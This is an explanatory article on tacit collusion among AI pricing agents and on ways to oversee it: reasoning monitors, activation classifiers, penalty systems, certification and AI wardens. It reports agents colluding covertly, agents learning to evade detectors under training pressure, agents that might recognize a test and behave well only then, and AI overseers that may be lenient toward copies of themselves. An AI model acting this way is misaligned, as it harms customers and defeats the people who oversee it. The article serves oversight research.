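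Collusion is easier to detect with access to the algorithms, as *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) points out. An investigator who has the algorithms can calculate the best reply to each, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did, but price records alone seldom contain enough information for that.

### Reading the agents' reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, so an overseer might hope to detect collusion by reading it. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested this with nine models that set prices for 300 rounds in markets with two or three sellers. Lee and Park compared the influences each model described with those visible in its prices. For instance, if a model wrote about a rival, they checked whether the rival's past prices helped predict the model's prices.

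With three sellers, GPT-5's reasoning matched its behavior better than any other model's, but GPT-5 still charged more than the competitive price. The most collusive model accurately described its cooperative aims but not what influenced its prices. A model's reasoning can therefore be honest even when the model colludes, and an overseer who reads that a seller is watching its rival still has to decide whether this is ordinary business.

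Written reasoning can also stay the same while behavior changes. In another experiment from *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, researchers altered the small DeepSeek model's internal activity to make its pricing more or less collusive. The index of collusion ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, but none of seven AI judges could detect the change from the written reasoning. Because the researchers caused the change artificially, the experiment doesn't show how often behavior changes without a detectable change in reasoning, only that it can.

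### Reading their internal activity

Rose and colleagues looked for collusion in the numbers a model computes while it processes text. They had committees of four agents vote on 50 scenarios in fields such as medicine and finance. In half the runs, the researchers told some members to steer the vote towards a bad option and gave them a private channel to plan in.

The researchers trained a simple classifier for each of four open-weight models to separate the internal activity of colluding agents from that of honest ones. The classifier gives each agent a suspicion score. They tried five ways of judging a whole group, such as taking the highest score or comparing the two highest with the two lowest. Some also used the internal activity directly.

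Accuracy here is the chance that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Committee votes in fields left out of training | 1.00 for every model |
| Blackjack players using hidden signals | 0.99 to 1.00 with the best method for each model |
| Six other tasks, such as sabotaging a code review | Well above chance, but the best method caught only 38% of collusive runs at a 1% false alarm rate |
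| Agents that colluded without instructions | 0.73 with the best method, and about 0.5 with three of the five |

A detector that catches 38% of collusive runs with a 1% false alarm rate is less useful when collusion is rare, because most of its alarms would be false. If 100 of 10,000 runs were collusive, it would catch 38 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so 28% of its alarms would be correct. Rose and colleagues suggest combining evidence from several interactions but have not yet tested this on a large scale.

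The last row is the most relevant to tacit collusion. In that test, two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough of it to check. The researchers counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds, and the agents wrote about coordinating in only two of those. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of these agents may have judged the work badly. If so, the detector's weak result partly reflects honest mistakes counted as collusion.

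### Training against a detector

Penalizing agents during training whenever a working collusion detector raises an alarm can teach them either to stop colluding or to collude in ways the detector misses. Both avoid the penalty, so training rewards them equally. If alarms fall from 40% of runs to 2%, the overseer can't tell from the alarms alone which of these the agents have learned.

Idowu and colleagues warn that training agents against detectors could start an arms race between the two. There is already evidence of a similar problem with monitoring written reasoning, which Rose and colleagues describe as fragile under optimization pressure. An overseer can reduce the risk by keeping some detectors out of training and using them only for checks, and by auditing at random so that agents can't learn to behave well only when audited.

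### Borrowing from competition policy

Idowu and colleagues sort the ways people fight collusion into five groups and suggest a version of each for AI agents.

| Human mechanism | Version for AI agents | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sanctions | Lower rewards, fewer permissions or removal | It is hard to tell which agent is responsible, and a modified copy may return with a clean record |
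| Leniency and whistleblowing | Rewards for the first agent to report | False reports, which are expensive to check |
| Monitoring and auditing | Detailed logs, overseer agents and random audits | Similar agents may act alike without coordinating |
| Market design | Sealed decisions, limited information and new participants | Useful cooperation suffers too |
| Governance | Outside audits, gradual deployment and human shutdown | People can't review millions of interactions |

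One leniency proposal, by a researcher named Banerjee, would protect the first seller to cut its price by having the platform make up any revenue it lost when the others punished it. If the guarantee fully restores the profit from collusion, P equals C in the patience threshold (D − C)/(D − P). The threshold is then 1, and no discount factor below 1 is high enough to sustain collusion. The platform should never have to pay, because sellers that know about the guarantee have no reason to collude. But this works only if agents understand the guarantee, and they might learn to exploit one that is too generous.

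### A public system of penalties

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether penalties work better than a written rule. Two language models ran firms that chose how much of two products to make. The firms could collude by each taking over one product, so the researchers measured how much each firm specialized and how concentrated each product's supply became, compared with the competitive equilibrium.

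Some firms had no rule, and some had a written ban on collusion in their prompts. Others were subject to a "governance graph", a published map showing how a firm could move from good standing to a warning, a fine and a suspension, and how it could return. An ordinary program, not a language model, watched for suspicious patterns and applied the penalties. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and could reach 100%.

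| 90 runs of each kind | No rule | Written rule | Enforced penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings of models. The written rule had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini scored higher with it than without it.

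The idea behind the system is that the expected penalty should be at least as large as the gain from colluding:

pS ≥ G

To deter collusion, a penalty must satisfy pS ≥ G, where p is the probability of the penalty, S is its size and G is the extra profit from collusion. If collusion earns a firm an extra 100 and the chance of a penalty is one in four, the penalty has to be at least 400. This works even if the firms don't care about the rule.

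The experiment may overstate the benefit because the program penalized specialization and concentration, the same two measures the researchers used to score collusion. Firms that had learned to collude in some other way would have scored as less collusive. Profits did fall by 16%, but fines may account for part of that. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only markets with two firms and that agents might learn to work around fixed thresholds.

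### Certifying agents in advance

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that firms should need a certificate showing that an AI agent prices competitively before they let it make market decisions. Examiners would keep their tests off the public internet and replace them often. They would test the agent alongside copies of itself, agents known to collude and agents known to compete, and judge it by its prices and profits, not its reasoning. A firm that later changed the agent's prompt or retrained it would lose the certificate.

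An agent might recognize the test and behave well only while it lasts. The paper compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which met emissions limits during official tests but not on the road. Examiners could check the agent's internal activity for signs that it recognizes the test, but they would again face the problems of training and trusting a detector.

Certificates can also be narrow or broad. A certificate for one product and one prompt provides little evidence about other uses, but one that covers every use of a model would require far more testing.

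### From the laboratory to real markets

Critics of such proposals object that laboratory markets are too simple. Real sellers face uncertain demand, unequal costs, new competitors and regulators, any of which might prevent collusion.

The certification paper replies that this objection would rule out any lesson from simulations, and that nobody can measure collusion precisely in a real market without knowing the demand. It adds that some features of real markets make collusion easier, such as stable competitors and predictable seasons. This last point is only half convincing, because varying demand, changing competitors and unequal sellers all tended to weaken collusion in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues and by Keppo and colleagues.

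Field evidence suggests that higher prices are not confined to simulations. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* cites studies that link pricing algorithms to higher margins at German petrol stations and shared rental software to higher rents in the United States. Neither link proves tacit collusion. Landlords who use the same software, for example, may also be sharing private data through it, which is a more direct form of coordination.

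### Why the law allows tacit collusion

Competition law generally punishes agreements, so tacit collusion is usually legal, even though it may harm customers as much as a secret deal would. The certification paper argues for a stricter rule. It argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion only because it is hard to prove and hard for people to sustain, and that it may not be hard for AI agents to sustain.

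Opponents of a stricter standard for software argue that it would be unfair and might distort competition, because a manager may lawfully watch a rival's prices and respond to them. A special rule for machines is hard to justify in markets where people collude as well as machines do, but easier to justify in markets with three or four sellers, where people who can't talk to each other usually fail to collude and some learning agents succeed.

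The paper proposes putting the burden of proof on firms that use these agents. Lawmakers have taken smaller steps, including a California law that makes it easier to bring a collusion case without direct evidence of a conspiracy. A company that oversees its own agents has more freedom than a court because it can retrain or separate agents that behave suspiciously without proving they had an agreement.

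### When the overseer is also an AI

Many of these measures would need AI overseers, because people can't watch so many interactions. The certification paper includes a small test of one, in which the same DeepSeek model acted as a warden that could fine two sellers. The index of collusion fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, well within the margin of error.

The fines were probably too small. Without a warden, each seller earned 27.4 per round, compared with 22.3 under competition, so the expected fine needed to be about 18% of profit to cancel the gain. The warden's fines were generally a few percent. The test therefore can't show whether an AI overseer would do better with larger fines, or whether this one was lenient because it was judging copies of itself.

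Researchers have yet to test directly whether an AI overseer would tacitly coordinate with the agents it supervises. They could plant known violations and vary whether the overseer is a copy of those agents or a model from another developer, and whether it is told which. They would also need to repeat the test over many rounds, since an overseer and its agents might learn to trade favors. Goel and colleagues' finding that models grade similar models too generously is a reason to expect lenient oversight, but those models were grading test answers and had nothing to gain from leniency.
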